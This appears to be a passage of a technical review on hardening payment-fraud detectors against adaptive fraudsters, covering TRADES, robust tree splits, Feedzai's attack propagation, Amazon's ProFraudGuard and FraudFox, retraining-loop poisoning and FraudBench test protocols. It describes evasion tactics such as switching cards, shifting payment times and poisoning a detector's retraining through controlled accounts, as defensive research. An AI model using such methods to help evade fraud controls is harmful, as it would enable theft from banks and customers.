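The clean error is the share that the detector gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a permitted change could flip. Their training loss has a term for each part:

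L(θ, x, y) + β · max over x′ in A(x) of D( f(x′), f(x) )

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered record. D measures how much the detector's output changes between the original and the altered record, and β weights that change. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence for D, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In the logistic example D is 0.105, so the total loss is 0.201 + 0.105 = 0.306 with β = 1, and 0.831 with β = 6. The loop is almost the same, except that the attack has to start from a slightly shifted record, because D is at its minimum at the original and its gradient there is zero.

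Zhang and colleagues varied β on two image datasets:

| β | Photographs, clean accuracy | Photographs, robust accuracy | Digits, clean accuracy | Digits, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

On photographs, increasing β from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about four. Increasing it from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by only six more points and lowered clean accuracy by another five. On digits, robustness came with almost no loss of clean accuracy, probably because digits are easier to tell apart. Fraud is more likely to resemble the photographs, since criminals try to make their payments look ordinary, but a bank would have to measure this trade-off on its own data, using recall and false alarms instead of accuracy.

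The second term does not use the label, so TRADES can also learn from unlabelled records. This is useful for payments, where labels arrive weeks late. But the term rewards consistent scores even when they are wrong. If the detector wrongly approves an unlabelled fraud, the term will train it to approve altered versions of that fraud too.

### Decision trees and robust splits

The loop above does not work on the gradient-boosted trees that many banks use, because the gradient of their score is zero almost everywhere. A tree sends each record left or right at a series of thresholds and gives every record in the same final group, or leaf, the same output. A small change to a feature therefore usually has no effect on the score until the feature crosses a threshold, and then the score jumps. An attacker can still try different values and observe the score, and *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial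 Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) showed that very small changes fool ordinary boosted trees.

Developers can find altered frauds by such a search, add them to the training data and retrain the model. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports results of this method for cyberattack detectors built with XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees. The added copies amounted to 25% of the original training set. Accuracy on unaltered records fell by only 0.1 points. Accuracy was 32% under a medium-sized attack, but 7% under an attack of the size used in training. Retraining also creates new weak points, which the old altered records may not reveal.

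Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph had tried a closer equivalent of the neural-network loop in 2016, generating new altered records at every round of boosting. This made the model harder to fool by changing a few features but easier to fool by making small changes to many. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happened because boosting never revises the trees it has already built, so the first trees, which were trained on few altered records, remain as weak points. When a neural network is trained, each batch can change every weight.

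Their alternative changes how the algorithm chooses each threshold and leaves the data unchanged. An ordinary algorithm tries many thresholds and picks the one that best separates the classes. The robust version scores each threshold by how well it separates the classes after the attacker has moved records across it.

This example uses eight payments and a single feature, the amount. The legitimate payments are €20, €40, €60 and €210, and the frauds are €95, €100, €240 and €400. A fraudster is willing to reduce a payment by up to €40. The table shows Gini impurity as the measure of separation, which is 0 when each side of a split contains only one class and 0.5 when both sides are evenly mixed. An error is a legitimate payment in the mainly fraudulent group or a fraud in the mainly legitimate one.

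| Threshold | Impurity, no attack | Impurity, worst case | Errors, no attack | Errors, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €77.50 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 1 | 3 |
| €50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2 | 2 |

Ordinary training sets the threshold at €77.50, and the fraudster evades it by cutting the €95 and €100 payments to about €60. Robust training sets it at €50, and no fraudulent payment can be cut that low. However, the honest €60 payment is then classified as suspicious.

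The worst case is hard to find. If 20 records are close enough to cross a threshold, the attacker can arrange them in 2²⁰, or about a million, ways, and the algorithm has to evaluate thousands of thresholds. For boosted trees, Chen, Zhang and colleagues check only four arrangements, in which the records all stay where they are, all move left, all move right, or all swap sides. They take the worst of the four scores as the threshold's robust score. Across 11 datasets, the change needed to fool the model grew by a factor of 1.15 to 5.18. Accuracy usually changed little or fell by a few points, but on one genetic dataset it dropped from 96.5% to 88.0%.

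Chen, Wang and colleagues, whose ranking of falsification costs appeared in the previous section, build those costs into the split. A record counts as movable only if the attacker's budget covers moving it across the threshold. They can also rule out changes to legitimate records. Their algorithm assigns the movable records one at a time to whichever side makes the split worse. On four test datasets, it found a worse arrangement than the four-case shortcut did at 88% or more of the splits. With the same plain distance budget, the change needed to fool the resulting boosted trees was 1.25 times as large as for the earlier robust trees and 2.78 times as large as for ordinary ones.

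The researchers tried the full method on a detector of malicious links posted on Twitter, with about 296,000 training records. The best of 19 models raised the attacker's total cost by a factor of 10.6 over ordinary training. It was also more accurate and produced fewer false alarms than a robust model trained with the same allowed change for every feature. This is the best argument for including attack costs when training the trees, although the test drew its attack costs from the same cost categories as the training.

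Two of their other results should worry a bank. On the genetic dataset, the false-positive rate of the boosted trees rose from 2.6% to 7.4%. Nearly tripling the false alarms would overwhelm a fraud team even if the original rate were much lower. On a dataset in which 90% of the records belonged to one class, their robust random forest reached 92% accuracy mostly by rarely predicting the other class. Fraud makes up far less than 10% of a bank's records, so training with a plain distance budget could easily produce a detector that seldom flags anything.

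Later methods differ mainly in flexibility and speed. According to *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021), TREANT lets developers describe the attacker with rules but runs an iterative calculation for every split. GROOT limits the attacker to a range for each feature and computes the worst-case impurity directly. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) instead builds robustness into the boosting loss.

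Gerlach and colleagues compared these methods on six datasets, including a sample of up to 10,000 records from the public online-payments data. TREANT mostly failed to finish within 48 hours on the three largest datasets. Random forests that used GROOT, or the splitting rule of Chen, Zhang and colleagues, gave the best robustness for their training time. For tree models, software can prove that no change within the distance budget flips the classification of a given record, which is usually impossible for large neural networks. Such proofs would be valuable in model validation, but they tended to take longest for the models that had performed best.

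### Feedzai's attack propagation

All these methods alter the features the detector reads, but a fraudster can change most of those features only indirectly, by changing the payment itself. Researchers at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection to banks and payment firms, therefore built a training loop that attacks the raw fields and then carries each change through to the derived features (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023, *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*).

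They explain the need for this with a feature that counts a card's payments over the past 24 hours. An attack on the feature itself could change the count from 5 to 12. To produce that record in reality, someone would have to move seven other payments into the same 24 hours, which would also change the derived features of those payments. The altered record may not match any real payment history.

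The training loop has six steps:

1. Compute the derived features and train an ordinary detector on unaltered payments.
2. Train separate models that estimate how a card's history features change when a payment happens earlier or later.
3. Sample some of the frauds in the training data. For each one, search for the changes to raw fields that lower its score most within the budget.
4. After each trial change, update the derived features and score the payment again.
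5. Replace the sampled frauds with their altered versions, still labelled as fraud, and run more rounds of boosting.
6. Attack all the frauds in a separate validation set and measure performance. Return to step 3 until it stops improving.

Some updates in step 4 are exact. If a card has spent €1,200 in the past hour and the fraudster cuts the current payment from €100 to €50, the total becomes €1,150. If the fraudster changes to a new card, the count of recent payments goes back to 1. The effects of changing a payment's time are harder to calculate, because the change alters which payments fall within the past hour or day. For busy groups, such as all payments to a large retailer, the software looks up the average value at the new time. For a single card, it uses the models from step 2, which were trained on payments that the researchers had shifted in time by between a minute and a week.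 Some features were hard to estimate, and the researchers removed them after checking that the detector did about as well without them.

The budget is a score from 0 to 100 that Melo and colleagues set after interviewing fraud experts. They describe the values as illustrative.

| Change to the payment | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the IP address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time, by up to a week | up to 18 |
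| Amount, from 2% to five times the original | up to 26 |
| New card number, other card details unchanged | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

The researchers trained detectors against attacks with budgets of 30, 65, 82 and 100. A budget of 30 rules out changing cards, 65 allows it, 82 covers every change except to the time, and 100 covers everything. The software finds attacks by trying a range of values for every field, keeping the most effective change and repeating. This method beat random search at nearly all budgets, but random search also did well, and its success rate rose from about 20% to 80% as the budget grew. Switching to another card was one of the most effective attacks.

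The data covered about 180 million transactions from a payment network. Melo and colleagues kept the 34 million made without the physical card, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. That share is high partly because they included every card with any fraud but only 5% of the others. They used ten weeks for training, the next four for validation and the last six for testing. The detector used LightGBM, another library for boosted trees, and started from about 250 derived features designed for a production system. The ordinary detector scored 0.42 on their main measure, average recall over all false-positive rates up to 1%.

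Under moderate attacks, adversarial training prevented a drop of about 30% in this measure. Under the most aggressive attacks, the ordinary detector did no better than random guessing, while the adversarially trained ones remained useful. On unaltered payments, the adversarially trained detectors lost 4% to 7%, and those trained against the strongest attacks lost the most. If these percentages are relative to the ordinary detector's score, the largest loss was from 0.42 to about 0.39.

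Training against a stronger attack did not always help. Detectors trained at budgets of 65 and 82 were similarly robust, probably because both budgets allow a change of card, and the detector trained at 30 did best against weak attacks. A bank that expects mostly small adjustments would therefore get a less effective detector by training against the strongest attacks. Attacks on timing took about four times as long to compute, so the researchers tried only two budgets for them.

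The experiment is unusually close to practice in its data, features and choice of model. It also complicates Chen, Zhang and colleagues' explanation of why earlier adversarial boosting failed, because Feedzai's loop updates an existing boosted model with altered frauds and still improved it a great deal. Later trees can evidently correct many of the early ones' mistakes. But the test attacks used the same costs and types of change as the training attacks, and a different search might find gaps that this one missed. The loop also alters one payment at a time, whereas a real fraudster may plan a whole series. And a false-positive rate of 1% is far above what a bank could accept at European fraud rates, so the results are weak evidence of performance at the very low rates such a bank would need.

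There is little public sign that anyone has extended the full method. Feedzai's page for the paper listed no follow-up study in August 2026. Later benchmarks have concentrated on attacks against the detector's own features. *TabularBench* (2024), which compares adversarially trained neural networks on tables, describes feature engineering as secret and inaccessible to attackers, and Zeng and colleagues mostly freeze the features that a lender computes internally. Neither works out how altering a payment would change the features computed from a card's history. Melo and colleagues wanted to compare their results with white-box training and to try more datasets. They also proposed training a detector on data from before a known change in fraudsters' behaviour and testing it on later data, which would show whether simulated attacks prepare a detector for real ones.

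## Training against a simulated fraudster and retraining after deployment

The methods described so far alter known frauds within limits that developers specify. Developers can also train a second model to simulate a fraudster, so that it can generate new kinds of fraud and change tactics as the detector improves.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) sets out the underlying idea by treating detection as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Measuring features costs money, and so do the classifier's mistakes. The adversary changes features only when doing so is profitable, as under the utility budget described earlier.

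In principle, developers could look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Dalvi and colleagues considered this impractical because the number of strategies grows too quickly as features are added and real opponents do not play optimally. They instead calculated only the best attack on an ordinary classifier and the best reply to that attack. They assumed that each player knew the other's costs, and they ran their experiments on spam. Researchers have since used games to select a fraud detector's features and trained artificial manipulators in simulated markets, as later sections describe.

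### Amazon's ProFraudGuard

*ProFraudGuard* (Singh, Kumar and Nagarajan, 2026) replaces the calculated attack with a language model that learns to write fraudulent business registrations for an online store. The detector must classify each new account in less than a second, using little more than a business name and an email address, because there is no purchase history yet.

The generator earns a reward for each registration it writes, and the reward has four weighted parts:

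- evasion, equal to −ln D(x), where D(x) is the detector's score
- novelty, equal to 1 minus the similarity to the closest past record
- a reward for correct formatting
- a penalty for copying legitimate customers

Singh and colleagues call this inverse reinforcement learning, which normally means inferring the rewards that explain someone's observed choices. Here that would mean inferring fraudsters' aims from their past registrations, but the evasion reward comes from the detector's own score. A registration scored at 0.9 earns 0.11 for evasion, and one scored at 0.1 earns 2.30. These rewards equal the detector's loss on a fraud, so the generator plays the same role as the worst-case search in min-max training. It learns where the detector is weak, but not what real fraudsters want or what their methods cost them.

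Training proceeds as follows:

1. Train a detector on labelled past registrations.
2. Have the generator write a set of registrations, and label them all as fraud.
3. Update the detector 4,016 times on a mixture of real and generated registrations.
4. Score new groups of generated registrations with the updated detector. Adjust the generator so that registrations with above-average rewards for their group become more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour.
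5. Return to step 2, for six rounds in all.

The loop runs offline at the end of each day. Only the detector, a small language model with added numerical features, handles live registrations.

The original detector learned from 200,000 records covering two years. The researchers compared it with two updated versions on about 18,000 investigator-labelled registrations from a later month.

| Detector | Precision in the top 10% of scores | PR-AUC |
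|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Updated with fraud from a fixed generator | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Updated against a learning generator | 0.91 | 0.59 |

The test set had 18,000 registrations. Among the 1,800 in its top 10%, the best detector found about 1,640 frauds, and the original found about 1,550. At least 9% of the test registrations must therefore have been fraudulent. Precision would be lower where fraud is rarer.

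For the middle row, a fixed language model wrote about 50,000 synthetic fraud examples from a prompt. Training on them made the detector worse, which Singh and colleagues attribute to bad formatting and repetition in the examples.

They also report that the system uncovered 21.51% more fraud that had evaded earlier detection. The original detector accounted for 18.46 points of that gain in a week of registrations, and training against the generator added the other 3.05, about a seventh of the total. The projected 17.6% improvement in annual savings comes from an offline analysis.

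### What the convergence proof covers

Two models that train against each other may never settle down. Singh and colleagues prove that after H rounds of N detector updates, the smallest expected squared gradient of the detector's objective is at most of the order of

1/√(HN) + 1/H

A gradient near zero means further small updates would barely improve the objective. The detector could still perform poorly, or fail against frauds the generator never produced. The proof assumes that the objective is smooth, that the gradient estimates are bounded and, in effect, that the generator has found its best strategy at the start of each round.

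With six rounds of 4,016 updates, the first term is 0.006 and the second is 0.17, each multiplied by an unknown constant. The proof also assumes that the updates within a round do not build up in one direction. If they do, the second term becomes N/H at the stated step size, or about 670, which makes the bound useless. The measurements are more reassuring, because PR-AUC dropped by almost 11% in the early rounds as the generator learned to evade the detector, but then recovered while the gradient shrank.

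### Does simulated fraud resemble later fraud?

The best evidence that it does, at least enough to be useful, comes from the later test month. The generator had not seen that month's registrations, but training the detector against it improved how well the detector ranked them. This partly meets the test that Melo and colleagues at Feedzai proposed, although nobody showed that fraudsters had changed their behaviour in that month.

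The evidence is indirect, however. Singh and colleagues did not check whether the newly caught frauds used tactics the generator had invented. Both updated versions of the detector used three months of recent registrations, but the researchers did not report a version updated on those registrations alone, which would have isolated the effect of the generated fraud. A more direct test would store the generated examples, wait for new kinds of fraud to appear, and measure whether those frauds are closer to the stored examples than to past fraud.

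Another weak point is that the training procedure labels everything the generator writes as fraud, although an honest new business could easily submit a similar name and email address. The penalty for copying legitimate customers is meant to prevent this confusion, but the published results do not include a false-positive rate on honest applicants, which would show whether it works.

### Labels that arrive late or never

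Unlike real frauds, generated frauds come with instant labels. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *TRIDENT-Seq*, a study of payments at Ant International, that chargebacks can arrive months after a payment.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that arrive late from labels an institution never receives because its model rejected the case. If the delay is unrelated to the model's decisions and to the true label, performance figures are out of date but otherwise sound. If rejected cases never receive labels, the figures are biased, and waiting longer does not remove the bias.

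For payments, this bias is one-sided because missed fraud eventually leads to chargebacks, while wrongly blocked payments stay hidden. In their Coinbase study, Tan and colleagues estimate how many payments were wrongly blocked by using approved payments that scored just below the blocking threshold.

Detectors can also stop catching frauds that they once blocked well. Once a rule stops a tactic, no new confirmed examples arrive, and the rule starts to look unnecessary. Tan and colleagues therefore remove a rule only if it fails on both recent outcomes and the older data that first justified it.

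### How often to retrain

Most production systems retrain on a fixed schedule, according to *When to Retrain* (2026), and the old model stays in use while engineers prepare the new one. Regulated institutions wait longer because staff must validate software before releasing it, as *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out.

Suppose labels take 14 days to arrive, a bank retrains its detector weekly, and validation takes five days. A detector that has learned from the first day of a new fraud then goes live 19 to 26 days after that day. Daily retraining cuts the delay to 19 or 20 days, but no retraining schedule can cut it below the 19 days that labelling and validation take.

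In the Coinbase data, periodic retraining raised recall by 4.1 percentage points and precision by 4.2 over the full nine weeks, compared with a detector left unchanged. On a set of 55 high-value frauds, however, it lowered recall by 3.7 points. That is a difference of only two frauds, but it shows that a detector can improve on average while getting worse at catching the frauds that matter most.

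Getting labels sooner does not always help. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), which did not use fraud data, cutting the label delay improved results on some data streams but made them much worse on another.

A bank can also try to reduce the number of labels it needs. Han and colleagues first trained a model on 24.5 million unlabelled payment histories, then tuned it on labelled payments. For a digital wallet, a model tuned on 10% of the labels, including 76 confirmed cases of fraud or chargeback, outperformed one trained from scratch on all the labels, including 732 such cases. Detectors built this way could respond to a new tactic after fewer confirmed cases, but the bank would still have to wait for those cases.

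### Poisoning the retraining loop

Retraining also gives fraudsters a way to influence the next detector. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) describes an experiment on insurance claims in which flipping 5% of the training labels cut recall from 88% to 47%. Few outsiders can change a bank's labels, though. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) argues that fraudsters would also struggle to insert enough transactions to affect a large production system.

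*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) shows that a targeted attack may need very few poisoned transfers. It simulates a fraudster who controls 30 customers' bank accounts and makes transfers resembling each customer's habits. Transfers that the detector misses are added to its training data as genuine, so the fraudster can steal more as the detector is retrained. When the attacker had partial or no knowledge of the detector, the poisoned transfers made up only about 0.01% to 0.02% of all transactions. Such a small share was probably enough because many features compare a transfer with the same customer's history, so the attacker only has to distort the victims' histories.

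The defence is adversarial training designed around this fraudster. At each retraining, the bank takes these steps:

1. Train the detector as usual.
2. Select some genuine transfers. Keep the amount and time, which a thief can imitate, and change details such as the recipient's account and the internet connection, which a thief usually cannot.
3. Recalculate the features based on the customer's history and score the altered transfers.
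4. Replace the originals with the altered versions that passed, label those as fraud and train again.

The researchers tested six detectors over two simulated months, using about 476,000 transfers from an Italian bank. The table shows the average amount stolen across three attack strategies, with retraining every two weeks.

| Detector | No knowledge, undefended | No knowledge, defended | Full knowledge, undefended | Full knowledge, defended |
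|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | €187,000 | €1,000 | €424,000 | €102,000 |
| Random forest | €55,000 | €4,000 | €294,000 | €89,000 |
| Support vector machine | €291,000 | €25,000 | €920,000 | €247,000 |
| Logistic regression | €256,000 | €63,000 | €673,000 | €295,000 |
| Neural network | €267,000 | €114,000 | €502,000 | €326,000 |
| Random forest with anomaly detector | €53,000 | €49,000 | €274,000 | €207,000 |

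Boosted trees benefited most against an attacker with no knowledge, which is encouraging because many banks use them. The defence works mainly by catching the first attempt. Once a fraud gets through, the detector can still start treating such fraud as normal, and in some tests the amount stolen grew faster from week to week than without the defence.

Generic adversarial training did far worse. Paladini and colleagues trained the neural network on the single-step gradient attacks used in image recognition. Compared with no defence, thefts rose by 13% when the attacker had no knowledge, and fell by only 4% with partial knowledge and 6% with full knowledge. Filtering outliers from the training data did not consistently help, because the fraudulent transfers looked normal. Retraining weekly instead of every two weeks made little difference overall, but against the neural network, an attacker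 with full knowledge stole almost twice as much under weekly retraining.

The tailored defence increased false positives by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. These detectors already flagged 4% to 9% of genuine transfers. At a starting rate of 5%, even a 13% increase means 6,500 more false alarms per million genuine transfers. The results also favour the defence because most of the frauds were synthetic, the attacker's data came from the same bank, and the researchers designed the defence with their own attack in mind.

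### Amazon's FraudFox

FraudFox adapts without retraining the underlying detectors. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe how this Amazon system combines scores from several models and changes how much each one counts as confirmed outcomes arrive. It uses a Kalman filter, a method that keeps an estimate together with a measure of its uncertainty and revises both after each observation:

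w ← w + aK(z − y)

The vector w holds the weights on the models, y is the combined fraud probability, and z is 1 if the order proves fraudulent and 0 otherwise. If the system gives a fraudulent order a probability of 0.2, the error is 0.8, and models that scored the order highly generally gain weight. The gain K is larger when the weights are less certain. The forgetting parameter a is 1 in the standard filter. When a is above 2, each update increases the uncertainty, so newer orders count for more than older ones.

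Fraudsters who probe a detector for gaps tend to end up placing orders that it only just passes. Butler and colleagues therefore give each order an importance of βe^(−αD), where D is its distance from the decision boundary, so importance is highest at the boundary.

They derive the boundary from costs. For an order worth v, the system should investigate when the fraud probability reaches

1 − (vd − c) / (v(m + d) + f)

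where m is the profit margin, d the share of the order's value lost to a missed fraud, c the cost of an investigation and f the cost of annoying an honest customer. With m = 0.1, d = 0.9, c = $5 and f = $20, the threshold is 0.43 for a $50 order and 0.14 for a $500 order. It never falls below 0.1, so expensive orders do not all go to investigators. The formula assumes that the store earns nothing on an honest order once it is investigated. If such sales usually go ahead, the threshold for the $500 order falls to 0.05.

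Investigators can check only a limited number of orders, so the system tries many values of α and β and many mixes of fraudulent and honest examples. It discards any setting if another both allows more investigations and catches more fraud per investigation. When staffing changes, managers can switch among the remaining settings.

Butler and colleagues report a visible fall in losses after deployment but show it only on a graph without numbers. They also ran a synthetic test in which a reliable model and a nearly useless one swapped roles. The filter recovered, and did so faster with forgetting, while fixed weights kept failing. This confirms that reweighting works when at least one model can still detect the fraud, but it cannot help when none can.

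FraudFox also depends on labels, so it takes less time to update but must still wait for outcomes. It emphasizes orders near the boundary, where undetected frauds recorded as honest are likely to be found, so the filter would learn most from those wrong labels.

### When to adapt and when to prepare

Fast adaptation is the better choice when a fraud lasts longer than the delay before labels arrive and existing models already detect some sign of it. It also suits changes that nobody could have simulated, including changes in honest customers' habits. Adversarial training is more valuable when an attack may end before labels arrive, when a single success makes the next theft easier, or when investigators can describe what fraudsters can change. However, it causes extra false alarms even when nobody is attacking.

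A bank can make a rough comparison. Adversarial training pays for itself if

n × T × L × q > C

where n is the number of new fraud waves a year, T the days before an adapted detector goes live, L the daily loss during a wave, q the share of that loss that advance training prevents, and C its annual cost in false alarms, missed ordinary fraud and staff time. With two waves a year, 20 days of delay, losses of €50,000 a day and 30% prevented, the benefit is €600,000 a year, or about €1,640 a day. Halving the delay would halve the value of preparing in advance.

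Training against a simulated fraudster can also be combined with retraining after deployment. ProFraudGuard's loop can run daily, and Paladini and colleagues repeat their defence at every retraining, so the simulated attacks change as the detector does. The hardest number to estimate is q, because most published figures come from attacks the defenders designed themselves.

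## Testing a detector against adaptive attacks

A detector with no defence can look robust if testers use a weak attack, or one that mostly produces impossible records. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that defences are extremely difficult to evaluate correctly.

### A procedure that an auditor can repeat

A bank's validation team could run the test below, and an auditor could repeat it from the written record.

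1. Write down the threat model before attacking anything. Besides the validity rules, the mutability mask and the budget, it should state what the attacker knows. Simonetto and colleagues provide ten scenarios to choose from. They combine five levels of access, from the complete model down to similar data from another bank, with knowledge or ignorance of the validity rules.
2. Split the records by date. Train on the oldest, set the decision threshold on a later period and keep the latest period for the test.
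3. Measure recall, the false-positive rate and PR-AUC on unaltered records.
4. Attack only the frauds that the detector catches, and enforce the rules, the mask and the budget at every step of the attack.
5. Start from several random points, and keep adding steps until the success rate stops rising.
6. If the detector uses decision trees, choose a black-box attack that needs only its scores or decisions. Run that attack on neural networks too, as a check on the gradient attack.
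7. Add at least one attack that the developers did not use in training.
8. Report clean and robust results together, with the number of frauds attacked, the number of valid successes and the spread over repeated runs.

Suppose the test period contains 2,000 frauds and the detector catches 1,600. One attack gets 250 of those through with valid records, and a second attack gets another 150 through. The testers should count all 400, because a fraudster needs only one method that works. The attack success rate is then 25%, and recall falls from 80% to 60%.

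A larger budget should never make an attack less successful, and an unlimited budget with no mask should defeat almost any detector. If either check fails, the attack is faulty. Baviskar varied the attack budget on a credit-default model and measured AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter above a random borrower who repaid. AUROC fell from 0.735 with no attack to 0.712, 0.658 and about 0.56 as the budget grew.

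### Errors that make a model look robust

In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, one loan model correctly flagged 68.3% of the risky loans. Two older gradient attacks produced no valid record that fooled it, so its robust accuracy against them was also 68.3%. A better gradient attack, CAPGD, cut that to 0.2%. CAPGD adapts its step size, starts from two different points and repairs the record during the attack.

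A detector sometimes withstands every gradient attack but fails against a search. On network traffic from hijacked computers, one neural network kept 96.1% accuracy against all the gradient attacks but fell to zero against an evolutionary search. Another had 94% accuracy after 100 rounds of the search, less than 40% after 200 and zero after 1,000. Adversarially trained models need the same tests. One of the loan models that Simonetto and colleagues trained this way had 51.7% robust accuracy against CAPGD alone, but 14.7% against a combination of gradient attacks and search.

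Carlini's *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* suggests running an attack for at least 1,000 steps from random starting points, because an attacker who can compute ten steps can also compute 1,000. That reasoning doesn't apply to a card fraudster who has to submit a real payment for every attempt, but a bank looking for its detector's weak points can still run as many steps as it likes on its own copy.

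Testers can also pick an attack that does not work on the model. Gradient attacks barely affect tree models, so a careless tester would wrongly conclude that they are robust. Zeng and colleagues therefore test trees with black-box attacks, but these can also give very different results. On anonymised card payments, their XGBoost model had a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. It had a PR-AUC of 0.002 under HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's decisions. HopSkipJump normally finds the smallest change it can that flips a decision, with no limit on its size, and the paper doesn't report a limit, so the two figures may not be comparable.

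A model that flags everything is impossible to evade, so robust accuracy on frauds means little without the false-positive rate. In *TabularBench*, a large comparison of neural networks, an adversarially trained network called TabNet had the best robust accuracy on phishing websites among models trained without synthetic data, at 91.8%. On unaltered sites, it had 99.4% recall but only 62.6% precision. Half the sites were legitimate, so it must have flagged about 59% of the legitimate ones.

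### FraudBench's datasets and protocols

Zeng and colleagues built FraudBench to measure how much the results depend on when testers enforce the validity rules. They draw a random 10% sample from each of four public datasets and keep a fifth of it for testing. The last column shows roughly how many frauds or defaults each test set contains.

| Dataset | Records | Share of frauds or defaults | Frauds or defaults in each test |
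|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymised card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% | 10 |
| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 590,540 | 3.5% | 410 |
| Lending Club loans | 1,340,968 | 20% | 5,400 |
| Simulated card payments (Sparkov) | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | 150 |

The three model families are a small neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the probabilities from logistic regression, XGBoost and the neural network. The main attack is CAPGD with ten steps. Testers can apply it under four protocols:

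- A: attack without any rules.
- B: run the same attack, then discard the invalid records.
- C1: repair the record after each step.
- C2: repair the record after each step and also apply the mutability mask.

The next table shows how many valid records changed the undefended neural network's decision, averaged over three runs. It leaves out the anonymised card data because nobody can write validity rules for columns whose meaning is unknown.

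| Protocol | Loans | Online payments | Simulated card payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3.7 | 0 | 0 |
| C1 | 2,071.0 | 93.7 | 17.0 |
| C2 | 2,832.3 | 4.3 | 13.0 |

A tester who used protocol B on the loans would find fewer than four successful attacks and might approve the model, although an attack that follows the rules from the start yields 2,832.3 with the same budget. On the online payments, PR-AUC under protocol B is 0.433, the same as the clean score. No altered record passed the filter, so this score apparently measures performance on unaltered payments.

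The contrast is between attacks that ignore the rules and attacks that follow them. It does not mean that FraudBench's attack is hundreds of times better than earlier ones. CAPGD's original design already included repairs, but Zeng and colleagues left the rules out for protocols A and B.

PR-AUC can also fall when an attack has no valid successes. On the anonymised card data, the attack changed no decisions but lowered PR-AUC from 0.683 to 0.598 because some frauds ranked lower. A bank whose investigators review the highest-scoring alerts would miss some of those frauds.

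### Why the loans and the online payments differ

Adding the mask raised the number of valid successes on the loans and almost eliminated them on the online payments. The total number of decisions the attack changed, including those changed with invalid records, explains the difference. Zeng and colleagues publish the valid share of all changed decisions, so dividing the number of valid successes by that share gives the total.

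| Dataset and protocol | Valid changes | Valid share | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, C1 | 2,071.0 | 73.2% | about 2,829 |
| Loans, C2 | 2,832.3 | 100% | 2,832 |
| Online payments, C1 | 93.7 | 47.4% | about 198 |
| Online payments, C2 | 4.3 | 100% | 4 |

On the loans, the total hardly changed. The attacker could fool the model just as often by changing only the fields a borrower controls, such as the amount and the stated income. The mask raised the valid count because it freezes credit-bureau fields, such as the numbers of open and total accounts, so the attack can no longer break the rules that link them. The repair under C1 corrects the instalment but does not fix, for example, a record with more open accounts than total accounts.

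For the online payments, the mask removed about 98% of the changed decisions. The model relied mainly on features that the payment platform computes, which the mask does not let the attacker change. Whether a mask protects a detector therefore depends on how much the detector relies on features the attacker can change.

Neither count is a good estimate of real losses. The figure of 4.3 is probably too low, because the distance budget rules out switching to another type of card and the mask leaves out the indirect ways fraudsters change computed features. The loan figure is probably too high, because some of the altered loans may really be less likely to default.

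The loan count may also include good borrowers. PR-AUC under attack was 0.105, well below the 0.20 that random ranking would give. The lowest possible value when a share π of the records are defaults is

1 + ((1 − π)/π) × ln(1 − π)

With π = 0.2 this is about 0.107, so the attack made the model rank almost every default below almost every repaid loan. To do this, the attack almost certainly had to make repaid loans look riskier too, and the published procedure does not restrict it to defaults. A lender would want to know how many defaulters the model approved only after the attack.

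### Which defences helped

Zeng and colleagues compared adversarial training with input clipping, which resets any value more than three standard deviations from the average to that limit. Both defences use the neural network. The test uses protocol A on the anonymised card data and C2 on all other data. All figures are PR-AUC.

| Dataset | No defence, clean | No defence, attacked | Adversarial training, attacked | Input clipping, attacked | Ensemble, attacked |
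|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymised card payments | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| Online payments | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Adversarial training gave the best result for the neural network on the three datasets with validity rules. The gain on loans is far larger than the variation between runs. The gain on online payments was 0.041 over three runs, which could be chance because the scores had a standard deviation of 0.033 without the defense and 0.023 with it. The gain on simulated payments could also be chance, although comparing the runs pair by pair might settle the question.

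The drop in PR-AUC from 0.598 to 0.580 on the anonymised card data is not evidence that adversarial training does harm, because the standard deviations exceeded 0.2. Each test had only about ten frauds, so a change in the rank of one can move PR-AUC considerably.

Input clipping never improved the score. The attack moves each standardised feature by at most 0.1, so most altered values stay well within the normal range and clipping doesn't change them. But clipping also removes information about unusually large payments, which probably explains why the score fell from 0.501 to 0.326 on the simulated data.

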